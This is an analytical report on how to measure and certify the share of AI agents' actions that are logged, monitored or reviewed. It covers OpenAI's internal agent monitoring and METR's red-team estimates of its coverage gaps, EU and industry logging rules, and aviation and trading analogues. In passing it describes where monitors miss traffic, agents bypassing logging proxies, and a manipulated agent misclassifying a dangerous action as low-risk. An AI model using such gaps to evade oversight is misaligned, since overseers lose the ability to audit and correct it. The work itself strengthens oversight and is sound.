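A shop could instead give each high-risk action more weight. If each one counts as much as ten low-risk actions, coverage in the example falls from 99.5% to 95.4%. With a weight of 100 it falls to 74.9%, and with a weight of 1,000 to 54.5%. Any of these weights might be reasonable, so whoever picks the weight largely determines the result. Few readers could interpret the weighted figure either, because it is no longer the share of anything they could count.

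Weighting actions by the money involved is more natural. The shop could report the share of pounds refunded that have an adequate record, which an accountant would understand at once. But looking up a customer's home address would then have zero weight because it involves no money, even though it could do serious harm if the wrong person got the address. One £2,000 refund would also count as much as a hundred £20 refunds, although the smaller refunds might lead to complaints from a hundred customers.

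Counting every action equally lets anyone with the records recompute the figure, and nobody has to decide which actions are dangerous. Sorting actions by risk requires judgement, and a company that does its own sorting has a reason to put actions that are awkward to oversee in the low-risk group. Some actions are also hard to sort in advance. For example, changing the email address on an account may look harmless, but the agent could then send a password reset to the new address.

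The simplest remedy is to publish the counts for each group side by side. For June, the shop would report 100% for low-risk actions and 50% for high-risk ones, and a certifier could set a separate minimum for each. This still requires a definition of high risk, but a reader who disagrees with the definition can see its effect, which isn't possible with a single weighted figure.

Averages over time have the same weakness. If the log failed for one hour, about 1,390 records would be lost. That is more than the roughly 1,000 missing records a 99.9% threshold allows over 30 days, but less than the 3,000 it allows over 90 days, so the deployment would pass if coverage were measured over the longer period.

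### OpenAI's figures for its own agents

OpenAI's internal monitoring is a good public example of how much the denominator matters. In March 2026 the company said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, which comes from AI agents that write and run code for its staff. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the remaining traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from bespoke or local setups, and OpenAI said it was working to close the gap. In standard coding deployments, the monitor could see the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results.

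Outside researchers then made their own estimates. From 21 July to 11 August, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring system from inside the company. They had access to its code, internal documents and monitor settings, and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They studied the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and did not evaluate the changes OpenAI was already making. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the work as a pilot, and one of its main subjects was the fraction of agent activity that OpenAI monitored.

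METR's estimates are for traffic through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the Responses API, which software uses to send work to OpenAI's models. The table shows the estimates alongside OpenAI's figure from March.

| Figure | What it is a share of | Period | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% monitored (OpenAI) | Internal coding traffic | March 2026 | The company's own figure, with the remainder given as "less than 0.1%" |
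| 75% to 94% eligible (METR) | Internal agent traffic through the Responses API, from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | The system on and before 21 July 2026 | Substantial, in both directions |
| 99.2% eligible (METR) | The part of that traffic used by internal Codex agents | The same | Reported as a single estimate |
| About 10% unmonitored (METR) | Eligible internal Codex traffic | May to July 2026 | Substantial, because OpenAI had not logged the data needed |

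METR's lowest estimate, 75%, doesn't show that OpenAI's claim of 99.9% was false. The estimate is for a much wider class of traffic than coding, and it describes the system four months later, when the company may have had more agents doing different work. The closest comparison is between the 99.9% and METR's 99.2% for Codex. The uncovered share is still at least eight times as large in METR's figure, 0.8% against less than 0.1%, but the two groups of agents may not be the same, and their work may have changed between March and July.

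The estimate of 10% is the more awkward one for OpenAI, because it concerns the difference between eligible and actual coverage. If 99.2% of Codex traffic was eligible and a tenth of that went unmonitored, the monitor read about 89% of all Codex traffic. METR did not publish the 89% figure, and it is rough, since "on the order of 10%" could easily mean 5% or 20%, which would put actual coverage at about 94% or 79%. OpenAI's staff had found the gap before the exercise and fixed it while the researchers were there. METR's estimate does not extend back to March, so it can't show that the 99.9% was wrong when OpenAI published it. But if the same gap already existed in March, the 99.9% could only have been true of eligible traffic, and most readers would have thought it meant traffic that a monitor had read.

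(This 10% is not the 10% from the separate Hugging Face investigation, which was a gap in recording.)

The two eligibility estimates also illustrate pooling. Codex traffic is part of the wider class, and almost all of it was eligible, so the eligible share of the remaining traffic must have been well below the average. If Codex made up half of the total, between 51% and 89% of the rest was eligible. If it made up three-quarters, the range would be 2% to 78%. These Codex shares are hypothetical, but they show why somebody worried about OpenAI's other agents would learn little from the Codex figure.

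All of these figures exclude some activity. Bot Mutiny reports that METR left out agents on OpenAI's internal research inference service because it could not determine how much traffic the service carried. If that traffic were a quarter the size of the traffic METR assessed, and none of it were eligible, the range of 75% to 94% would fall to between 60% and 75%. The monitor also did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began, although METR heard that OpenAI had monitored a subset of them between March and June.

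Other results were more favourable. Information that OpenAI showed METR suggested that the monitor failed with an error on less than 0.2% of requests and that, with minor exceptions, it received everything the agent had seen. An error rate of 0.2% would still be twice the 0.1% allowed for a deployment that must reach 99.9% coverage.

Early press reports left out parts of the denominator. *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, kept the restriction to models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 but omitted the Responses API, so the figure appears to cover all of OpenAI's internal agents running on those models. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, described the same range as a share of traffic from OpenAI's "strongest models". Neither is a serious error in a news story,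 but an insurer using reports like these to compare two companies could easily compare figures with different denominators.

OpenAI responded that the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards as it expanded the system. It also told METR that it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards and had significantly changed the system's intended coverage. METR has not evaluated these claims. Even if the intended coverage has changed as described, actual coverage would need to be measured separately. Outsiders can't easily recompute METR's estimates because the 61-page report is private and OpenAI had the right to redact the public summary, although METR says it endorses every finding in the summary.

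A week after METR's post, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) gave the company's own account of the newer system. The system has four layers, followed by a human response. The layers, from lowest to highest, are activation probes that look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations, a reviewer built on a language model, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. The paper also covers audits of current internal traffic, a kind of check that could establish actual coverage. A layered system makes the word "monitored" even less precise, since a probe that takes little compute might examine nearly every action while an investigative agent examines very few. A single percentage for such a system should come with the name of the layer it describes.

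### What a coverage claim has to state

Zhao's rule that a checkable claim must fix its terms before anyone looks at the evidence applies to percentages too. For a coverage figure, an outsider would need at least the following:

1. **The form of oversight.** The claim says whether the actions were recorded, monitored or reviewed, and what counted as a pass. For a layered monitor, it names the layer.
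2. **The unit.** "Traffic" is not enough, because it could mean requests, sessions or tokens. A claim about actions also explains how to count a batch.
3. **The scope.** The claim lists the agents, models, tools and types of run that it includes, in terms that do not depend on whether the oversight system saw them.
4. **The exclusions.** The company gives the size of each one, or admits that it doesn't know.
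5. **The period.** This means start and end dates, and any change to the system between them.
6. **Eligible or actual coverage.** If the company can give only the eligible share, it should not use the word "monitored" or "recorded" for it.
7. **The counts for each risk group.** They come with the definition of each group and with any weights used in the total.
8. **The source of the total.** The claim identifies who counted the actions and from what, and how far off the count could be.

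OpenAI's March statement met this standard fairly well. It named the form of oversight and the general scope, and described where the uncovered traffic came from. But it didn't specify the unit of "traffic", and the later estimates show that it mattered a lot whether the 99.9% was eligible or actual coverage.

For June, the shop's claim might read as follows. Between 1 and 30 June, the refund agent, with its helper agents and trial versions, took 1,000,000 actions on real accounts, counting each refund in a batch separately. Records pass all five tests for 5,000 of the 10,000 actions that moved money or changed payment details, and for all of the other 990,000. The 10,000 figure comes from the card processor and the customer database, and the 990,000 figure comes from the agent's own log, which may have missed some actions. The claim excludes test copies, which took about 40,000 actions on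 invented orders. This claim is much longer than "99.5% coverage", but if it were false, a certifier could show that using the processor's statement and the shop's log.

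## Do any rules or certification schemes already set such numbers?

Even with a claim as exact as the one for June, the shop would find no rule for judging whether its coverage is high enough. The EU AI Act, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the agent standard AIUC-1 all call for logs, but none of them sets a minimum share of actions that a company must record, monitor or review. Such numbers are easier to find outside AI, in the approval of aircraft software and the reporting of share trades.

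### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The refund agent probably falls outside both annexes, but the duties are still relevant because they are the closest thing in EU law to a coverage requirement.

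The European Commission's *Article 12*, part of its online edition of the Act, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer (the organisation using it) monitor its operation. This requirement concerns what the system is able to log, so it is closer to a rule about eligible coverage than one about actual coverage. If a fault made the system lose 5% of the relevant events in June, a regulator might object that the log no longer gave an appropriate level of traceability, but Article 12 doesn't specify how many lost events would be too many.

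The Act does set a minimum time for keeping logs, which is six months for both providers (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) and deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both retention rules cover only logs that exist and are under the company's control, so a company that recorded half of its agent's actions and kept those records for seven months would meet them.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people in charge must be able to understand the system's output, override it and stop the system. The article sets no share of outputs that they must review, except for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. There, the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it,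 which amounts to 100% review coverage, with two reviewers, of identifications that lead to action. This requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, although people would probably want it most in those fields.

The same systems have the strictest logging rules. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Police who search recorded footage this way must also document each use in the case file. So where EU lawmakers wanted full coverage, they required it for "each" action in a narrow class of dangerous actions and never set a percentage such as 99.9%.

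None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law signed on 8 July (full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The updated copy of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu has the new dates and the same logging requirements. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amending law mentions agents by name only in a list of codes for the kinds of AI that a certifier may assess, where "Agentic AI" appears under emerging technologies.

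### Disagreement about what the logs must contain

Without a number, companies have to interpret the Act's general wording, and their interpretations vary. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, none of which show up in a log of system events. If so, a company could log every tool call and still leave out events that matter under the law.

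In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) list five ways in which logging can fall short of the Act. A company might miss whole categories of event, omit required fields, delete logs too early, log only by hand or by sampling, or fail to link logs to the version of the system. Their inclusion of sampling suggests that they read the Act as expecting a record of every relevant event, though its text doesn't spell this out. They also count measuring accuracy without setting a pass mark as a gap, but they list no equivalent gap for logging.

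Their software looks for such gaps in companies' answers to compliance questionnaires. It scored 0.831 overall, where 1 means no missed gaps and no false alarms. On retention it scored 1, because it only had to compare the stated period with six months. A simpler tool that matched similar text scored 0.23 on retention. The test covered only 41 answers about nine AI systems, and a questionnaire answer is weaker evidence than a log. Still, the only logging rule with a number was also the one the software checked without error, which gives some support to numerical requirements in general.

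Companies that deploy agents also seem unsure about the unit. *Article 14 at runtime* asks whether certifiers expect evidence of oversight for each action, each session or each day, and calls this the largest uncertainty its author hears about from deployers. He also believes that European standards work still focuses more on models than on their actions. He promotes a tool for per-action logging, so he has an interest in the answer, but Article 14 does not specify which of these units it requires.

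### Standards and certificates that companies can use

A coverage number could still enter EU practice through a technical standard. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish its work. Once the Official Journal publishes those standards, authorities will presume that a company following them meets the matching duties in the Act. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to meet any coverage figure in such a standard, though they could comply another way.

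ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging for AI systems, is the obvious place for such a number. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it at the final-draft stage, and iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* is a catalogue entry for the European draft. The topics include secure storage, third-party access, log quality, and the balance between detailed logging and privacy. VDE, a German engineering association, summarises what appears to be the same standard and lists three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated checks, and human intervention. These summaries describe which events should be logged but mention no minimum share that must be logged successfully. A single figure would be hard to justify in a standard meant for every kind of AI system, from spam filters to trading agents.

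ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is already used to certify organisations, but the certificate covers an organisation's system for managing AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments, and not the results of one deployment. The standard's control on event logs, A.6.2.8, requires logs at least while the system is in use and lets the organisation decide which other phases of the system's life to log. ISMS.online's *AI system recording of event logs*, from a company that sells compliance software, advises customers to record decisions, changes and how exceptions are handled. Two organisations could both hold the certificate while one recorded 99.9% of its agent's actions and the other 90%.

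AIUC-1 comes closer to certifying an agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls. According to Schellman, the standard's first accredited auditor, the start-up helps the customer fix gaps and then tests the agent in production for problems such as data leaks and unsafe tool calls. Schellman then audits the evidence independently and does no consulting. The start-up repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

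AIUC-1's logging control, E015, is mandatory but doesn't set a minimum share of actions to log. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* reproduces the control, which requires logs of the system's processes, actions and outputs "where permitted", to support investigations and audits. The control is due for checking every 12 months, and the typical evidence for its core requirement is a screenshot of the logging code or configuration. A screenshot is reasonable evidence that somebody turned logging on. But when the fault in the refund agent's payment tool destroyed half of June's high-risk records, the configuration could have looked the same as it did in May. An auditor would have had to compare the log with the payments to notice the loss.

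### Two proposals for agent certificates

Researchers and vendors have proposed schemes that go further, though neither of the following is an adopted standard. Tuan and Sanyal propose pre-release testing that leads to a certificate, and they set numerical thresholds. An agent that passes at least 95% of its test scenarios is approved. If it passes between 80% and 95%, an authorised person must review it first, and below 80% the system blocks deployment. The scenarios must also cover at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements.

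The second number is far above what their methods achieved. The best method covered less than half of the requirements on average, and its highest result for any industry was 59%, in American healthcare. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that the 95% is a proposal that no agent in their pilot met, and they give no evidence that 95% is the right pass mark for behaviour either. With the 30 scenarios they used, an agent could fail one and still be approved, whether it had made a clumsy calculation or disclosed a customer's medical records. Their framework also requires a higher pass mark for agents with more autonomy, but the implementation they describe has only one pair of cut-offs.

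These are thresholds for test coverage, so an approved agent might keep no usable records once deployed. *AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from August, comes closer to addressing recorded coverage. Hillier's company, Certisyn, would have a commercial interest in such certificates. Under the draft, a company makes claims in eight areas, and the certifying system compares each claim with evidence. For logging, it compares what the company said it would log with what the log contains. It also compares the company's inventory of AI systems with signs of actual use, such as sign-ins and network traffic to model providers.

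This is a better test than a screenshot because it compares a stated scope with real records. Hillier also avoids pooling, because each of the eight areas receives one of three grades and the overall grade is normally the lowest of them. But the logging requirements set no percentage, and the draft doesn't cover the scoring method. Two runs on the same evidence must give the same result, but a reader can't work out how large a mismatch between the stated scope and the records would be acceptable.

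### Aircraft software

Tuan and Sanyal say that aviation solved a similar problem long ago. DO-178C, a standard that American and European aviation authorities accept for approving aircraft software, requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, which engineers call structural coverage. The requirement depends on the worst effect a failure could have, graded on five levels from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety).

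At Level C, tests must run every statement in the code. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires every decision to come out both true and false during testing. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Levels D and E have no structural coverage requirement.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the refund agent's payment tool pays a refund if the money is going to the original card and either the amount is at most £200 or a manager has approved the refund.

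| Test | At most £200 | Manager approved | Original card | Refund paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

If the rule controls only the line that makes the payment, test 1 alone runs every statement. Tests 1 and 2 produce both outcomes, so they achieve full decision coverage, but code that omitted the card check would still pass both. MC/DC needs all four tests, because tests 1 and 2 differ only in the amount, tests 2 and 3 only in the approval, and tests 1 and 4 only in the card. For a decision with *n* independent conditions, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. Here that means four tests instead of eight.

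At every level where the requirement applies, the target is in effect 100%. A developer who falls short has to explain each piece of code that the tests missed. The code may need another test or a better written requirement. If it is dead code, the developer should remove it. If it belongs to a feature that this aircraft doesn't use, the developer has to show that it can't run by accident. At Levels A and B, someone other than the programmer must check the coverage, and the aviation authority or its delegates review the evidence. If they don't accept it, the equipment can't be approved until the developer fixes the problem.

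Severity therefore changes the kind of evidence that DO-178C requires, but not the percentage. A certifier of agents could likewise require a record of everything, rather than of 99.99% of payments and 99% of order lookups. Payment records would have to pass all five tests of an audit-grade record, while lookup records could be simpler.

The effect of coverage thresholds is hard to separate from that of aviation's other safety practices. Airliner software has a very good safety record, but DO-178C also covers requirements, reviews and the control of changes, and nobody has run an experiment comparing aircraft with and without MC/DC. Coverage also can't detect a bad requirement. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down because of a faulty sensor reading. The software was following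 its specification. Boeing had also rated an unintended activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, which shows that thresholds based on severity depend heavily on who assigns the rating.

### The audit trail for American share trading

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders in American shares and options, is a closer match for recorded coverage than avionics coverage, which is about tests. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and regulators took months to reconstruct the trading. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the body that supervises brokers, to build one database that would follow every order from when a customer placed it until it was cancelled or executed.

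The plan that the SEC approved in 2016 set an initial maximum error rate of 5%. The rate is the share of reportable events for which the data does not "fully and accurately" reflect what happened in the market. This single figure covers both missing and false details, much as a pass/fail rule for audit-grade records would. Under the plan, the maximum was expected to fall to 1% one year after a firm began reporting.

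Brokers report their own events, and the central system checks the reports. It rejects those with invalid fields and looks for matches between the rest. For example, if a broker reports that it sent an order to an exchange, the exchange should have a record of receiving it. The system sends errors back to the firms, which have a few days to correct them. FINRA can investigate and discipline a firm with too many errors, and has fined brokers for late and inaccurate reports, but the firm doesn't automatically lose its right to trade.

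FINRA also used the error rate to decide when to retire OATS, its older audit trail. Brokers wanted to stop reporting to both systems, but FINRA would not retire OATS until the new system's error rate had stayed at or below 5% on first submission, and 2% after corrections, for at least 180 days. It applied the limits separately to five categories, such as rejected reports and failed matches between firms. Brokers met the conditions, and FINRA retired OATS on 1 September 2021.

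That is fairly good evidence that a numerical condition can work across a whole industry, but weaker evidence that the number measured accuracy. An automatic check catches a missing match or an impossible date but can miss a wrong detail that looks plausible, and FINRA's examiners still have to look for such mistakes at individual firms. The database also cost well over $100 million a year to run in the early 2020s.

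### What an agent certifier could borrow

The avionics approach depends on the code staying fixed. When a developer changes certified software, it has to work out which parts the change affects and verify those again. An agent changes much more often. In one month, the refund agent's supplier might release a new model, and the shop might connect a tool for loyalty points and revise its returns policy. Tuan and Sanyal tie their certificate to an exact version of the code, the model and the formal description of the industry's rules, and any change to one of them voids it. That is logical for a certificate based on tests, but the shop would spend much of the year without one. (A certifier could handle changes through surveillance and renewal instead.)

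Structural coverage also has no obvious equivalent inside a language model. Almost any message runs nearly all of the model's code, so testing the agent with a single greeting could come close to full statement coverage but reveal very little about how it handles refunds. But the payment tool and the gateway that writes the log are ordinary programs, so a certifier could sensibly ask for MC/DC on the few hundred lines that decide whether to pay a refund and whether to record it.

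CAT's approach handles change better because the error rate is measured on the records, whatever software produced them. If a broker replaces its trading system over a weekend, its reports go through the same checks on Monday. A coverage figure for an agent would work the same way, as long as the certifier kept measuring it.

However, CAT relies on a common record format and on counterparties that keep their own records, and agents mostly lack both. Every broker has to use CAT's format, whereas the proposed formats for agents' records are still individual drafts. The card processor also records the refund agent's payments, but when the agent looks up a customer's address in the shop's own systems, there may be no outside record of the lookup.

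The numbers don't transfer directly either. A 5% error rate would allow the refund agent 50,000 bad records in a million actions, fifty times as many as a 99.9% threshold allows. FINRA could accept a loose limit on first submission partly because brokers keep their own books and can use them to correct a bad report later. If the refund agent's only record of a lookup is the log entry that failed, the shop has no other record to correct it from.

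## How should the number be chosen?

The 5% error limit for share-trading data is too loose for the refund agent, so a certifier needs another source for the number. Nian and colleagues define seven thresholds but suggest no value for any of them, because what is good enough probably depends on each deployment's risks, regulations and policies. They mention three possible ways to find the values: asking experts, working from regulation, and measuring real systems. Regulation contains almost no numbers, and measurements would show what companies achieve, which may be more or less than is needed.

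Asking experts is more promising if the questions are about their own work. Few people could say whether a threshold of 99.9% is better than one of 99.95%, but an insurer can say how many unexplained wrong refunds a month it would tolerate, and a fraud investigator can say how many actions a typical case involves. Simple arithmetic turns either answer into a threshold.

### Working back from tolerable harm

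Recording an action doesn't stop it from doing harm, so what a coverage threshold limits is harm that nobody can later explain. The expected number of harmful actions without an adequate record is

*U* = *N* × (1 − *C*) × *h*

where *N* is the number of in-scope actions, *C* is recorded coverage, and *h* is the share of the unrecorded actions that are harmful. Suppose one in 2,000 of the refund agent's actions is harmful, or 500 a month. If the unrecorded actions are no worse than the rest, coverage of 99.9% leaves 1,000 actions without records, and on average 0.5 of them is harmful.

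A certifier who starts from a tolerable number *H* can rearrange the formula:

*C* = 1 − *H* ÷ (*N* × *h*)

If the insurer will accept one unexplained harmful action a month, the threshold depends on *h* as follows.

| Harmful share of unrecorded actions | Missing records allowed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2,000 | 99.8% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 99.98% |
| 5% | 20 | 99.998% |

If *h* is ten times larger, only a tenth as many missing records are allowed. But *h* is the hardest quantity to measure, because it describes actions that left no adequate record.

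There are good reasons to expect *h* to be higher than the average. One fault can cause both the harm and the gap. For example, a payment tool that crashes halfway through might pay a customer twice and never write its log entry. People also remove evidence on purpose. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on tracing cyberattacks, lists this among the reasons logs are missing, along with failure to collect logs from some devices and poor filtering of bulky file records.

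Gaps can also fall on sensitive actions by accident. OpenAI (2026) described a fault in the audit logs it provides to business customers. In November 2025 the company split one large service into smaller ones and failed to set a configuration variable on one of them. That service then dropped 18 types of event, including the creation and deletion of access keys, service accounts and users. OpenAI learned of the fault from a customer in February and fixed it in a little over two hours. It could rebuild some of the events, but it permanently lost the details of who had carried them out. The dropped events were mostly administrative, so losing them would hardly have changed the percentage of all platform activity that was logged.

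Tax data suggests how large the difference could be. The IRS, the American tax authority, estimated in 2022 that people misreport 1% of income when employers or others report it and withhold tax from it. The figure is 6% with reporting but no withholding, and 55% with little or no reporting. The analogy is loose, since taxpayers know which income the IRS can't see and some choose to hide it, whereas logs can fail by accident. But an employee who knows that one back-office tool keeps no records could also choose to use it to hide what they do.

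The unrecorded actions could also be safer than average, if the shop mostly loses bulky records of harmless lookups. The shop can partly check this by finding unrecorded payments on the card processor's statement and asking those customers what happened. Until it does, a cautious certifier should assume a high value of *h* for payments.

### Working back from an investigation

An investigator usually needs a sequence of records. If gaps are independent, the probability that an incident of *n* actions is fully recorded is *C*ⁿ.

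| Actions in the incident | 99% coverage | 99.9% coverage | 99.99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 25 | 78% | 97.5% | 99.75% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |

The refund agent averages five actions per conversation, so 99% coverage would be enough to reconstruct most single complaints. A fraud that ran through ten conversations would involve about 50 actions, and at 99% coverage the shop would be missing at least one record in about four out of ten such cases. It would need coverage of about 99.98% to have a 99% chance of a full record of all 50 actions.

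Fifty actions is fairly long for current tests of failed agents, but not extreme. *ReCast* (2026), which trains a model to find the step that caused a failure, used 175 failed runs from a public benchmark. These runs averaged 25.1 steps that could have caused the failure, and the longest had 59.

However, real gaps tend to cluster. Suppose the refund agent's log fails completely for 43 minutes, losing about 1,000 records and leaving coverage for the month at 99.9%. An incident whose 50 actions all happen within a couple of minutes has only about a 0.1% chance of falling in the outage, so about 99.9% of such incidents are fully recorded, compared with 95% if the gaps were independent. But an incident that does fall in the outage leaves no records to investigate. If the fraud's 50 actions are instead spread over the month, the chance of losing at least one record is again about 5%.

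Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, had a cluster like this in November 2024, when it lost about 55% of the logs it would normally have sent to customers during roughly three and a half hours (Cloudflare, 2024). With steady traffic and no other losses, that month's coverage would still have been about 99.7%. Yet if the losses were spread evenly, a refund that took five actions during the outage would have had only a 2% chance of being fully recorded. A certifier who cares about investigations should therefore limit the longest gap as well as the total number of missing records.

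Full records don't guarantee that the source of a failure can be found. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated methods could find the step at which a failure became inevitable. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked that step in each run. The researchers' main method found the right step 30% of the time with full records, and 17% of the time when it had the agents' outputs but not their inputs or the background information on the run.

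Better records therefore nearly doubled the success rate, but most of the steps still went unidentified. Finding out where a £60 refund went is usually easier than identifying those steps, and an investigator may well manage it with one order lookup missing. So the probabilities in the table are for the evidence being complete, which is only loosely related to how often the investigation succeeds.

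### Weighing the cost of more records

Engineers who run online services choose reliability targets partly by cost. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in Google's book on running such services, describes a service that earns $1 million and whose requests are all worth the same. Raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% gains 0.09% of the requests, worth $900, so it is worth doing only if it costs less. Google also warns that one step up in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the step before.

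The same calculation for the refund agent depends heavily on *h*. Raising payment coverage from 99.9% to 99.99% would save nine records a month. If one unrecorded payment in 200 leads to a dispute that costs the shop £60, those nine records are worth £2.70 a month, and few shops would bother to save them. If half of unrecorded payments lead to such a dispute, the nine records are worth £270, which many shops would consider worthwhile.

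The calculation also leaves out losses to anyone but the shop. A customer whose refund went to a stranger may lose more than the shop does, and the insurer can no longer price its cover. A certifier should count those losses too, because otherwise the threshold will be whatever suits the company that pays for the logging.

Storage is the smallest cost. If each record takes ten kilobytes, the million records from one month take ten gigabytes, which should cost no more than a pound or two a month to store. Keeping everything the model read could take many times more space, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest those inputs are valuable.

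Running the system takes more resources, because logging competes with other work. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2026) reports that the software company turned on audit events for one large group of projects at 06:30 on 19 May 2026, and at 12:47 postponed the jobs that process them while it dealt with an incident. This shows that engineers under pressure may put off audit work to keep the main service running, though the timeline alone doesn't prove that the audit events caused the incident.

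Privacy is a more serious objection. If the agent looks up a customer's address and the log stores the result, the shop has a second copy of the address to protect. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that thorough records can conflict with data-protection rules that require companies to keep as little personal data as possible. They suggest redaction, encryption and selective recording, but haven't shown which of these would leave a record good enough for an audit. Zhao recommends that an independent second record keep only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on who can see them and for how long.

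Another option is to log only a hash of the address, as Sharif's draft format does for payment details. Combining the address with a random number before hashing stops anyone from finding the address by guessing.

These methods mostly make each record smaller, so privacy seems a better argument for smaller records than for low coverage. The log could record that the agent viewed customer 5512's address at 10:04 for a delivery query, without including the address itself. Leaving 1% of lookups out of the log would protect few customers and make it harder to find out who had looked up the others.

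### Separate minimums by risk

Each of the three calculations gives a different result for a payment than for a status check, so a single threshold will be too loose for the payment, too strict for the status check, or both. Google Cloud's *Set realistic targets for reliability* similarly advises prioritizing the most critical software components and tolerating more failures in the others.

Irreversible actions need the highest minimum, but the size of the possible harm has to count as well. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls in its sample were irreversible and gives an email to a customer as an example. The refund agent writes to customers in nearly every conversation, so at least 200,000 of its million actions, or 20%, might count as irreversible by that standard. Nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering, where the mix of actions is different. Most of the agent's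 emails are harmless, and putting them in the same group as payments would bring back the pooling problem.

Anthropic's data gives certifiers only weak grounds for requiring fewer records where a person is involved. People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Anthropic's manual check found that the Claude model classifying the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

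*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) uses risk tiers to decide when a person must review an action. Reversible steps such as lookups and summaries need no approval. Medium-impact actions need an analyst's countersignature. Actions that are severe or hard to reverse, or that affect customers, need approval from a named person, with a written justification. The system logs tool calls in every tier, so the tiers change only how much people review. That seems sensible, because reviewing an action takes far more time than logging it.

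The main AI agent assigns the tier, which is a weakness because a mistaken or manipulated agent could put a dangerous action in the lowest one. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) avoids this by having whoever authorizes the agent decide in advance whether each kind of call may run automatically, needs confirmation or is forbidden. Ordinary software then applies these decisions without using a language model.

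A certifier that sets several minimums can either require a deployment to pass all of them, as Nian and colleagues do, or combine the results into one score. Requiring every pass prevents a good result in one group from making up for a poor result in another, but each extra test adds a chance of failing by bad luck. If a sound deployment has a 95% chance of passing each of seven independent tests, it has a 70% chance of passing them all. Applying all seven to each of three risk groups would make 21 tests and lower that chance to 34%. A certifier should therefore use few minimums. Judging each record by a single pass/fail rule helps, because one coverage figure per group then replaces most of the separate measures.

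### Does only 100% make sense?

Racioppi rejects any allowance for unrecorded calls. The target for Mandato, a proxy program that passes calls between an agent and its tools, is a record of 100% of calls, and "any gap is a defect, not a statistic". The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent can't go around it. The proxy checks each call against a signed permission and writes its decision to a hash-chained log. Racioppi designed it to fail closed, so a fault should stop the agent's calls instead of letting them through unrecorded. Mandato is still under construction. Racioppi plans to restart the proxy and interrupt its decision service on purpose to see whether any records go missing, but has no results yet.

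Zhao's proofs also support this position. Suppose the shop claims that *every* refund followed its policy. If a bad refund could have happened without changing any record outside the shop's control, the evidence would look the same whether it happened or not, so no auditor could correctly confirm the claim, whether coverage was 90% or 99.9%.

A certifier that allows 1,000 missing records assumes the gaps are accidental, but a thief who knows about the allowance could use it to hide 1,000 thefts.

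Zhao's argument applies to claims about every action, but a certificate can cover a weaker claim that is still useful. Suppose the card processor confirms that there were 10,000 payments, and the 9,999 with adequate records all followed the policy. Then at most one payment broke the policy, and an insurer can price that risk.

Google Cloud advises against a 100% uptime target, but its reasoning only partly applies to records. Google points out that users rarely notice the difference between 99.99% and 99.999% uptime, because their phones and networks fail more often than that. An auditor does notice a missing record, and can't recover it by trying again, as a user can when a page fails to load.

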